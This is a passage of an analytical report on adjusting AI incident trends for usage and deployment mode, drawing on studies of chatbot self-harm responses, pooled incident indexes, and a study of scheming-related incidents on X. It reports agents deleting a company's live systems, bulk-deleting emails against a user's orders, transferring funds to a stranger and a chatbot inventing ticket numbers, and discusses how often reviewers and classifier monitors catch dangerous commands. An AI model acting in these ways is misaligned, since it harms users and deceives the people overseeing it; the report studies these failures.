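Anthropic's March report (2026) says automation on the API "decreased sharply" between November and February. It would be surprising if businesses had become warier of automation during a boom in coding agents, and PPC Land instead attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. That is plausible, because Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API sample, and it splits a coding job into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. A job that a user delegated entirely could appear as many small tasks of other kinds. Anthropic's report doesn't test this explanation.

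The automation and augmentation categories don't match deployment modes. If a user pastes in a letter and asks for a translation, the conversation counts as automation, even though Claude only produces text for the user to accept or reject. If an engineer spends an afternoon refining a program with an agent that edits the files, the session may well count as augmentation, even though the agent acted throughout. An analyst who treated the share of automated conversations as the share in which the AI takes actions would get the trend in deployment modes wrong.

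In the June report, Anthropic (2026) used a scale closer to deployment mode, rating how much Claude decided for itself from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork (another Anthropic agent product) combined. About a third of the gap came from differences in what people made with each. The other two thirds came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they made the same kind of thing. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, and a single prompt in Claude Code. The analysis therefore separates mix from rates, much as Kitagawa's method does.

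Model choice explained only part of this difference. Among conversations that used Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The comparison covers products at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether either is becoming more autonomous.

### Tokens, downloads and growth rates

OpenRouter's records come closest to a public total of agent actions. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study how agents affect hiring. It counts a token as agentic if it belongs to a response that ends with a tool call. The columns below are in trillions of tokens, and the non-agentic figures are the total minus the agentic tokens.

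| Month | All tokens | Agentic tokens | Other tokens | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.23 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 21.42 | 1.82 | 19.60 | 8.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.89 | 38.90 | 37.99 | 50.6% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.26 | 371.10 | 112.16 | 76.8% |

In a year, agentic tokens grew about 200-fold and other tokens less than 6-fold. If harm per token stayed the same in both groups, agents' share of the harm would have risen sharply without any model getting worse. The data don't include harm, and they don't separate agentic use that requires approval from autonomous use.

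OpenRouter is also a small and probably unusual sample. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens. Its customers can choose among hundreds of models and leave at any time. The agentic share jumped to 15.4% in May 2025 and was back at 8.5% a month later.

A more basic problem is that tokens aren't actions. The average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 within roughly a year, according to *State of AI*, so token counts could have quadrupled with no increase in requests. Token use also varies by type of request. Borri and colleagues found that in mid-2026 an agent request consumed 48,282 tokens on average and a coding request 61,007, compared with 9,477 for other requests. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) says that agents use about fifteen times as many tokens per request,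 but Borri and colleagues' averages give a ratio of five or six.

The mode mix depends heavily on which of those ratios is used. If an agentic request uses five times as many tokens as any other, agents made about 40% of OpenRouter's requests in September 2026. If it uses fifteen times as many, they made about 18%. Both are far below the 76.8% a reader might take from the table.

The same averages give a very rough estimate of the number of actions. At 48,000 to 61,000 tokens per response, 371 trillion agentic tokens would be 6 to 8 billion responses ending in a tool call over 27 days. OpenRouter has about 2% of the market, so multiplying by 50 would give 300 to 400 billion worldwide. That assumes everyone else uses agents as heavily as OpenRouter's customers do, and I wouldn't calculate an incident rate from this estimate.

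Downloads are another indirect measure. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. He sorted them into tools that read data, analyse it, or change something outside the agent, which he called action tools. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

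Stein estimated use from download counts for 3,854 servers, the programs that package these tools, but a company that downloads a server once may call it a million times or never. He also points out that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, not its tools. The same file-editing tool can run with or without a person's approval. The shift towards action tools therefore shows that agents can do more, but not that fewer people are checking them.

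Other developers publish even less. Microsoft reported that the number of tokens it processed for customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, grew roughly 30% in one quarter, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. This figure doesn't include the total number of tokens or a breakdown by deployment mode. The table compares the published figures.

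| Source | Unit | Total | Split related to mode | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tool-call study | Tool calls | No | Person involved or not | No |
| Anthropic, Economic Index | Conversations and API tasks | No | Automated or augmented | Yes |
| Anthropic, June report | Autonomy scores | No | By product | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Code study | Sessions | Sample only | No | No |
| Wilmers and colleagues | Agent hours per employee hour | No | No | Yes, for one company |
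| Borri and colleagues | Tokens | Yes, for OpenRouter | Ends in a tool call or not | Yes |
| Stein | Downloads | Public tools only | Reads, analyses or acts | Yes |
| Microsoft | Tokens | No | No | Growth rate only |

### What the law asks for

Laws could require reports of how many actions AI agents take, but current laws focus on incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. Article 73 requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Nobody has a duty to combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

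Article 72 comes closer to requiring exposure data. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on them after they go on sale, and Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the same provision for developers of systemic-risk models. A provider might decide to count tasks for this purpose, but neither text specifies a method of analysis. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

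The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply only to a handful of frontier AI developers. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and don't require reports to be public. They probably would not have covered the deletion of PocketOS's database.

None of these laws, as Mengesha and colleagues describe them, requires a company to report the number of tasks, tool calls or users alongside its incidents. Even with perfect compliance, regulators would have the same problem as NHTSA, which receives crash reports without mileage. The EU's rule for general-purpose models also places the reporting duty on the developer, not the company using the model. If an agent wipes that company's database, the developer may never hear about it.

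Mengesha and colleagues write that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also includes China, because a 2023 Chinese regulation requires companies to report illegal content to the government. The disagreement is probably about whether illegal content counts as an incident.

### Why companies keep the totals private

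The most obvious reason is commercial. Competitors could see from a company's total number of tool calls how large its agent business is and, over several quarters, how fast it is growing. OpenRouter licensed its data to Borri and colleagues, who could publish only aggregated, anonymized results.

Publishing also carries legal and reputational risks. A count of actions by deployment mode would show how often customers ran agents with approval switched off, and a lawyer could use that against the company after an accident. The first company to publish an incident rate might look worse than competitors that published nothing, just as carmakers with more complete crash data can look less safe than their rivals.

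Privacy is a weaker reason. Anthropic says that privacy constraints prevent its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, which makes it harder to check Claude's labels. But counting all the calls doesn't require anyone to read them. Linking calls into sessions is technically difficult, but that only prevents a count of tasks, not calls.

### Pooled and confidential reporting

Other industries have found ways to collect information that companies would rather not publish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine of them, including nuclear power, medicine and rail. It concludes that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because people won't volunteer reports to an agency that might fine them. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers,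 such as pilots and technicians.

Overlapping reporting channels also make it easier to see what is missing. By one estimate, 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that came from other sources. Similarly, a model provider and a website owner could each report their part of an event involving an AI agent, as long as someone matched the reports to avoid counting the event twice.

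Insurers have a financial reason to want exposure data. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers build a shared incident database from public records and their policyholders' private data. The researchers would also like the US government to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymized reporting database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system.

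These databases would collect incidents, so they would improve only the numerator. For the denominator, Trout and colleagues suggest in their discussion of pricing that insurers work with model providers to track each policyholder's AI usage. A customer might accept this in return for a lower premium, much as some drivers let a car insurer record their mileage. The report also says that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so an insurer would need only a few partnerships to cover most usage. But the usage data would stay with that insurer unless the industry pooled them too.

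Trout works for an AI underwriting company and has an interest in a larger market for AI insurance. Still, the report gives insurers a reason to share their loss data. It argues that any advantage from keeping the data private is likely to erode quickly because AI changes so fast, so an insurer would give up less by sharing than it would in a slower-moving field.

A total pooled from only three companies might not stay confidential, because each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined size of the other two. Each company would reveal less by publishing an index, which sets its number of tool calls in each mode to 100 for a starting month and reports only the changes. Microsoft already does something similar for tokens. Together with incidents labelled by mode, the index would show whether a company's incident rate in each mode was rising or falling. It wouldn't show whether one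 company's agents were safer than another's, because each index would start from a different, unpublished number of calls.

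## What do the published attempts to adjust incident trends find?

Companies keep their usage totals private, so researchers who want to adjust incident trends for use have to estimate it from public figures. Mengesha and colleagues did this for chatbots and self-harm, and Trout and colleagues did it for generative AI as a whole. Both groups found that harm had grown more slowly than use. A study of AI systems that disobey or deceive their users found a steep rise in incidents, but it had no usage count with which to adjust the trend. None of the three studies split its figures by deployment mode.

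### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how many US conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm went wrong in 2024 and 2025, meaning that the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them. Incident databases hold only a handful of such cases, so they built an estimate in three steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled the number up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, and kept the roughly 18% who are in the United States. This gave about 34 million weekly chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
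2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot and every month.
3. OpenAI had also published test results on how its models respond in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from these that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to it.

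| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | Up 3-fold |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up 1.7-fold |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern, in which exposure grows and harm per exposure falls, "Mitigating". To test the label, they assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values from those ranges. The resulting weights were 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" (the trend is too flat to call), and 9.8% for "Escalating" (harm per conversation rises). They rate their confidence as medium.

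That test wrongly treats the four figures as independent. The number of harmful conversations is the number of relevant ones multiplied by the share of bad responses, so an error in the number of users affects both totals and mostly cancels out. The fall from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results and on how Mengesha and colleagues interpret them.

This reading requires several assumptions. OpenAI published some results only as graphs or relative percentages, and none for models older than GPT-4o, so the older models are assumed to have GPT-4o's rate. Other companies' chatbots are assumed to behave like ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Companion apps such as Character.AI are a particular worry, because they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The tests also used deliberately challenging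 conversations, so the 60% figure is probably too high for ordinary ones. If the tests overstate every model's rate by the same proportion, the trend still holds.

The yearly totals also don't show that the weekly number of harmful chatbot conversations rose and then fell. The same inputs give about 31,000 a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025, and about 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly number ended about where it started, even though the number of users grew sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

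Every conversation in this study is advisory, since the chatbot only produces text, so a change in the mix of deployment modes can't explain any of the fall. The study also counts bad responses, not injuries, so its result is closer to a failure rate than to an incident rate. It can't separate the effect of better models from that of better safeguards around them or a change in who seeks help from a chatbot. The method works only for harms whose exposure someone can estimate, and it gave no answer for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their attempts.

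### All incidents against all usage

Trout and colleagues tried to measure AI incidents relative to usage, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. They built one index of incidents and one of usage, covering generative AI from 2023 to 2025. Each index averages several series, all set to 1 in 2023, so a series that doubles has a value of 2 whatever its unit.

The incident index has four parts: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, a set of figures from OpenAI, and another from Anthropic. The last two include accounts the companies banned and content they reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer figures.

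By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen about 80%, to 19.6% of its 2023 level.

Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio without some of the series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the nine versions that left out one series, the 2025 ratio was between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. The other 36 versions left out two series, and the ratio failed to fall only in the one that dropped both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. That version had only company figures, with very little data for 2023, and its incident index jumped to 146.

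This test shows that the result doesn't depend on one source, but it can't detect an error that the sources share. One likely shared error is growing under-reporting, which Trout and colleagues themselves suspect, since journalists may lose interest in AI mistakes as they become routine. To explain the whole decline, the share of incidents that get recorded would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That seems like a large drop, but nobody has measured how the share has changed.

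The most closely matched comparison in the report shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only 12.5%. Trout and colleagues think OpenAI had become better at finding violations, which would hide some of the improvement. They could be right, but the data would also fit a violation rate that barely changed.

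They acknowledge the other weaknesses. Three yearly data points can't establish a statistically significant trend. The usage figures come mostly from consumers, while the report is about business agents. Companies also have reasons not to disclose their own failures. The incident index counts harm that companies prevented and claims untested in court alongside actual harm. Much of the index is also misuse, such as accounts Anthropic banned for abuse, which is not evidence that Claude malfunctioned.

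Even a perfectly measured ratio would leave out severity, and a 5.1-fold rise in mean severity would cancel out the whole decline. These invented figures, which use the growth rates of the two indexes, show that a shift towards acting modes could produce such a rise.

| Invented figures | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 19,260,000 |
| Advisory incidents, at $1,000 each | 98 | 277 |
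| Acting incidents, at $50,000 each | 2 | 100 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 19.6 |
| Total harm | $198,000 | $5,277,000 |
| Harm per task | $0.20 | $0.27 |

Incidents per task fall by 80% while harm per task rises by 38%. The table doesn't split tasks by mode, so it can't show whether acting systems became safer. The pooled ratio of incidents per task would be 19.6% whether acting tasks had grown 25-fold or 100-fold.

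Trout and colleagues describe rising worst-case losses alongside their falling ratio. Their examples range from Air Canada's refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit against Google over false claims in its AI search feature that cost Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also cite a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which they expect could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

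None of these examples shows a shift from advising to acting. Google's search feature wrote text that people read, and a refund policy is also text. This pattern is more likely to have arisen because advisory systems now reach far more people, and people rely on them for more important things. More incidents also make an extreme one more likely. The report's evidence on severity is therefore compatible with the mode explanation but doesn't support it.

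### Scheming-related incidents on X

In AI safety research, *scheming* means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social network X for real cases. Users post screenshots of such cases there, but news-based databases miss most of them because a coding agent that ignores an instruction rarely makes the news.

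The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word expressing suspicion or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how convincing the evidence was. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored 5 or more. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

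The category is wider than scheming, since it includes disobedience without concealment and concealment without disobedience, and 516 of the 698 incidents got the lowest qualifying score. Some incidents involve agents that acted, such as one that bulk-deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user was telling it to stop. Others are closer to advisory use. For example, over several months, Grok, the chatbot on X, gave a user made-up ticket numbers and review times for edits to an online encyclopedia, when no review system existed.

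| Count on X | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts flagged as possibly about scheming | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The last two rows correct for attention to scheming. Incidents grew nearly three times as fast as the flagged posts. The two should have grown at about the same rate if people had only become keener to post about scheming, so that is unlikely to explain the whole rise. People may also have learned to post better evidence, such as a screenshot of the agent's log instead of a complaint, which would raise the number of qualifying incidents even if agents behaved the same.

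Post counts don't correct for agent use. If people ran five times as many agent sessions, incidents could grow fivefold at a constant failure rate, while jokes and arguments about scheming hardly grew. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they have no count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. They list more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes of the rise. Several agent products came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025.

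A rough comparison with outside data suggests that growth in use could account for the whole 4.9-fold rise in incidents. Borri and colleagues' figures for OpenRouter show agentic tokens growing about 21-fold from September 2025 to March 2026, a slightly longer period. If agent use among people who post on X grew 4.9-fold, the incident rate stayed flat, and if it grew anything like 21-fold, the rate fell steeply. Tokens are a poor stand-in for sessions and OpenRouter's customers are unusual, so the comparison doesn't show that agents became better behaved, but it does mean the 4.9-fold rise can't be evidence that they became worse.

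Most of the harm was small or recoverable, with some exceptions. Claude Code ran a command that deleted a company's live systems, including 2.5 years of students' submissions. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury transferred tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny sum. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think misunderstanding may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming does. They also argue that deployment mode matters, because the same tendencies will do more damage if agents get access to more valuable systems. But they don't measure access, so they can't test how much of the rise it explains.

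The count has continued since March. According to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, the Loss of Control Observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's figure. The observatory is very likely the same project as the prototype behind the X study, since the UK's AI Security Institute has funded both.

The OECD entry, a machine-written summary of news coverage, doesn't give the observatory's method. If the method hasn't changed, the July figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The last month of the original study already had 319 incidents, so July was roughly level with early March, and June, with perhaps 160, was far below both. If the observatory changed how it counts, the two series shouldn't be joined. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in July, which probably made people more willing to report strange behaviour.

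### Which incidents reach the record

All three studies depend to some degree on what people notice and report. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize that an AI system caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

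Small changes at each filter compound. If each filter let through half of the events that reached it, about 1.6% of all events would reach the database. If each let through 60%, 4.7% would reach it, which is three times as many from the same number of events.

The filters probably also make incidents involving acting systems more likely to be recorded, since news-based databases pick up sudden events more easily than slow ones. When a system deletes a database, the damage is immediate and there is a log. Bad advice about a pension may cost someone more money, but the person may not find out for years and may never blame the chatbot. If so, a shift from advisory to acting use makes incidents more likely to be reported as well as more severe, and the record overstates how much the shift increased harm.

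Duplicates are another problem for databases built from news. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's monitor for 2025, but only three individual cases. For 2024 they found 8 entries and one case, so duplicates and general stories made a threefold rise look nearly tenfold. Events that stay in the news, such as deaths that lead to lawsuits, are the most likely to produce several entries, so duplicates can also make the record look more severe.

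Merging entries can cause the opposite error, counting separate incidents as one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cut 895 posts to 698 incidents, partly by merging similarly worded posts from the same 60 days that involved the same product and kind of action. As incidents become more common, two users are more likely to have the same kind of mishap within 60 days, and the method will sometimes count the two mishaps as one incident. The OECD's monitor merges far more, with a single entry for the observatory's July figures, which cover over 300 incidents.

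Reporting delays make incident counts for the latest months too low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* examined 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. A few very late reports raise that average. The curve fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, with nearly a fifth of reports arriving after more than six months.

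Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by nowcasting, which estimates how many recent cases have not yet been reported. On the fitted curve, about 59% of incidents are reported within 30 days, so 6 recorded incidents from a month ago imply a total of about 10 (6 / 0.59). The correction assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same, so if journalists start reporting faster, the estimate will be too high.

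The trend also depends on which date is used. When the researchers dated the self-driving incidents by when they happened, one of their models showed a rise of 44% roughly every three years, but the trend went down when they used the date of the report. Trout and colleagues don't correct for reporting delays, and lawsuits in particular can take a long time to file, so their incident index for 2025 is probably too low. That would make the 80% fall look larger than it was.

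### A correction model and its test

The public-health paper combines these corrections in one model. It first adjusts recent counts for reporting delay, then divides by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, and finally uses Google search interest to remove the effect of media attention. The researchers then assign each month to one of six phases, from "No Evidenced Occurrence" to "Rare and Mitigated", similar to the stages health agencies use to describe an epidemic.

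The media adjustment has a flaw that also affects the comparison with posts on X. People search for a subject partly because something bad has happened. If a wave of real harm doubles both incidents and searches, a model that removes the effect of searches will also remove some of the real increase in incidents. The researchers used the adjustment for deepfakes but not for self-driving cars, reasoning that media spikes after car crashes are short.

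California requires companies to report every self-driving car collision, so these reports can be used to test how well news-based records track incidents. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.199. When the researchers sorted both series into phases, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

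News coverage can make incident trends misleading. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell to almost zero, but the risk recorded in the AI Incident Database rose over the next six months because the press was covering the story.

The researchers also weighted the 75 incidents by severity. The number of incidents showed no trend, while the severity-weighted series rose slightly, but not statistically significantly. Only three incidents were rated above "minor", and the ratings came from a national security scale on which neither the 2016 Tesla death nor the 2018 Uber death counted as severe. These ratings are too limited to support any claim about severity. The researchers conclude that people who know the field should judge the phase, with the model as one input.

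This result is a reason for caution about incident trends for software agents, since self-driving cars are among the best-documented AI systems. But the database had at most four car incidents a month, and none in more than half the months. A database with more incidents might track reality better. Nobody can check this for software agents, because no mandatory record exists to compare against.

### What the adjusted trends say about acting modes

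| Study | What it counts | What it compares with | Result | Deployment modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Bad responses about self-harm | Conversations about self-harm | Down 44% per conversation | Advisory only |
| Trout and colleagues | Incidents, lawsuits, company enforcement | Users, messages, tokens, spending | Down about 80% per unit of use | All, pooled |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Scheming-related incidents on X | Posts about scheming | Up about threefold per post | Advisory and acting, not separated |

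The results are consistent with each other. Chatbots may handle conversations about self-harm better, and generative AI as a whole may cause fewer incidents per use, while agents may still cause a growing number of incidents. That growth may come from people using agents far more, or from the agents getting worse. The fall in the pooled ratio doesn't rule out the second explanation, since advisory use could be large enough to hide a rise in the agents' incident rate.

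The best evidence for improvement comes from the study least relevant to systems that take actions. OpenAI trained its models to respond better to people in distress, and their responses improved within months. A model can get much better at responding to distress without getting any better at telling a test database from a live one.

Incidents of the kind that agents cause seem to make up a growing share of the total. The X count grew 4.9-fold in about four months, while Trout and colleagues' incident index took two years to grow 3.8-fold. The sources differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. The share could be growing because companies are moving work from advisory to acting mode, or because agents are becoming less reliable. To separate these explanations, Shaffer Shane and colleagues would need to know how many agent sessions X users ran in October and in March, and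 how many required approval before the agent acted.

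## Can the two causes be told apart when models and deployment modes change together?

Counting agent sessions by mode doesn't help much if people change the model and the mode at the same time. Suppose a company runs an older model behind an approval gate, then replaces it with a newer model that acts without approval. The table gives invented incident rates for every combination of model and mode.

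| Incidents per 10,000 tasks (invented) | Approval-gated | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 40 |
| Newer model | 6 | 25 |

The newer model has about 40% fewer incidents than the older one in either mode, and removing the gate roughly quadruples the rate for either model. But the company sees only two of the four cells, 10 before the change and 25 after it, so a manager might well blame the newer model for the 2.5-fold rise.

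The two observed numbers fit other explanations equally well. If the older model would also have had 10 incidents without the gate, the mode makes no difference and the newer model is 2.5 times as bad. If it would have had 25, the models may be equally good and removing the gate explains the whole rise. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Another million tasks would make the 10 and the 25 more precise, but would not show how the older model does without the gate or how the newer model does with it.

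Kitagawa's formula can't fill the empty cells either, because it needs a rate for each mode in each period. The company could estimate the missing 6 if it had kept even 5% of the newer model's tasks behind the gate. Many products offer several modes at once, but according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gives users no way to intervene once a task is under way, so its gated cells stay empty.

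### Errors that nobody catches

The table contains incident rates, and an incident rate is not a failure rate:

incident rate = failure rate × share of errors that nobody catches

If an older model makes an error in 1% of tasks and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, incidents occur in 0.1% of tasks. If a newer model makes half as many errors but runs without review, incidents occur in 0.5% of tasks, five times the old rate. To keep the rate at 0.1% without review, the newer model would have to make a tenth as many errors as the older one.

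The failure rate and the share caught can also change together. For example, an older model might make 100 errors, of which reviewers catch the 90 obvious ones and miss the 10 subtle ones. If the newer model avoids 50 of the obvious errors, its failure rate is half as high, but the share caught falls from 90% to 80% and the same 10 subtle errors still cause incidents.

It therefore matters how many errors people catch, which can't be determined from approval records alone. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful reviewers could also have a rate this high, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one prompt in a hundred were dangerous. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests planting bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers notice.

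Anthropic has published a test of this kind. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did not run anything dangerous.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

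With that catch rate, removing the approval gate would raise the incident rate only slightly. The older model in the example would have incidents in 0.86% of tasks with approval and 1% without it. The newer model would have incidents in 0.5% of tasks without approval.

Anthropic ran the test to support a new setting, auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers caught only 6 that it missed. Auto mode counts as autonomous in the three-way division because no person confirms each step, yet on these figures it would be much safer than the approval gate it replaces. An analyst who assumes that autonomous use is always riskier could therefore get the direction of the mode effect wrong.

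The testers had no code of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

### How reliability changes the mode

People also decide how much to supervise a model partly by how well it has worked for them. In its earlier study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch for trouble instead of approving each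 step.

Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The fall in interventions is ambiguous for the same reason as the incident rate, since it could mean that the model made fewer errors or that people paid less attention. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

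Trust isn't the only reason people widen permissions. Claude Code used to ask for approval of every action by default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit their taste, and others because they were tired of the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Anthropic's later figures fit that explanation, since 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Fatigue would move people towards autonomous mode even if the model never improved.

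If better models were the main cause, autonomy should jump when a new model comes out. In Claude Code, the longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, instead grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They then became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled and the newcomers brought different work. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

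Models and deployment mode changed together at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, so their effects are harder to separate there. In March 2025, Cursor had about 2.5 times as many users of Tab, its autocomplete feature, as of its agents. By the time of its post describing the shift, after the release of models including Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users. Cursor says the shift was slow at first, then rapid as those models came out.

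The deployment mode itself can also reduce supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to provide less of it. A reviewer who returns after an agent has worked for three hours has much more to read than one who has followed each step.

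### Accounting and causation

If better models lead people to supervise less, Kitagawa's split is correct as accounting but doesn't identify causes. Suppose people run 20% of tasks autonomously with the older model and raise the share to 40% with the newer one because it is more reliable. (These shares are borrowed from Anthropic's figures for new and experienced users.) With the rates in the two-by-two table, incidents fall from 16 to 13.6 per 10,000 tasks.

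Kitagawa's formula gives −7.3 for the lower rates and +4.9 for the change in mode mix. In this example the release caused both changes, so its effect is the sum, −2.4, and the +4.9 should not be attributed to a separate decision about permissions. If the release had led people to run more than about 53% of tasks autonomously, it would have increased incidents, even though the newer model had lower incident rates in both modes.

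One could object to separating the causes at all. A developer who ships a better model and wider permissions in the same product is responsible for both, and it doesn't help a customer who has lost data to learn that the model would have been safer behind a gate. The objection is strongest when the developer chooses the mode, as Anthropic did on 14 August 2026 when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users and administrators who had fixed another setting.

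It is weaker when users choose for themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands to run without a prompt. Even so, the design of the product affects what users choose. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that 80 involved actions the user had set to approve automatically. Some of these users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files. (Without a denominator, the 80 reports can't show whether automatic approval is riskier.)

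The objection is reasonable for deciding who should pay for the harm, but the company in the two-by-two table still has to decide what to change. If it blames the newer model and goes back to the older one without restoring the gate, its incident rate will rise from 25 to 40. Keeping the newer model and restoring the gate will lower the rate to 6.

### When only one thing changes

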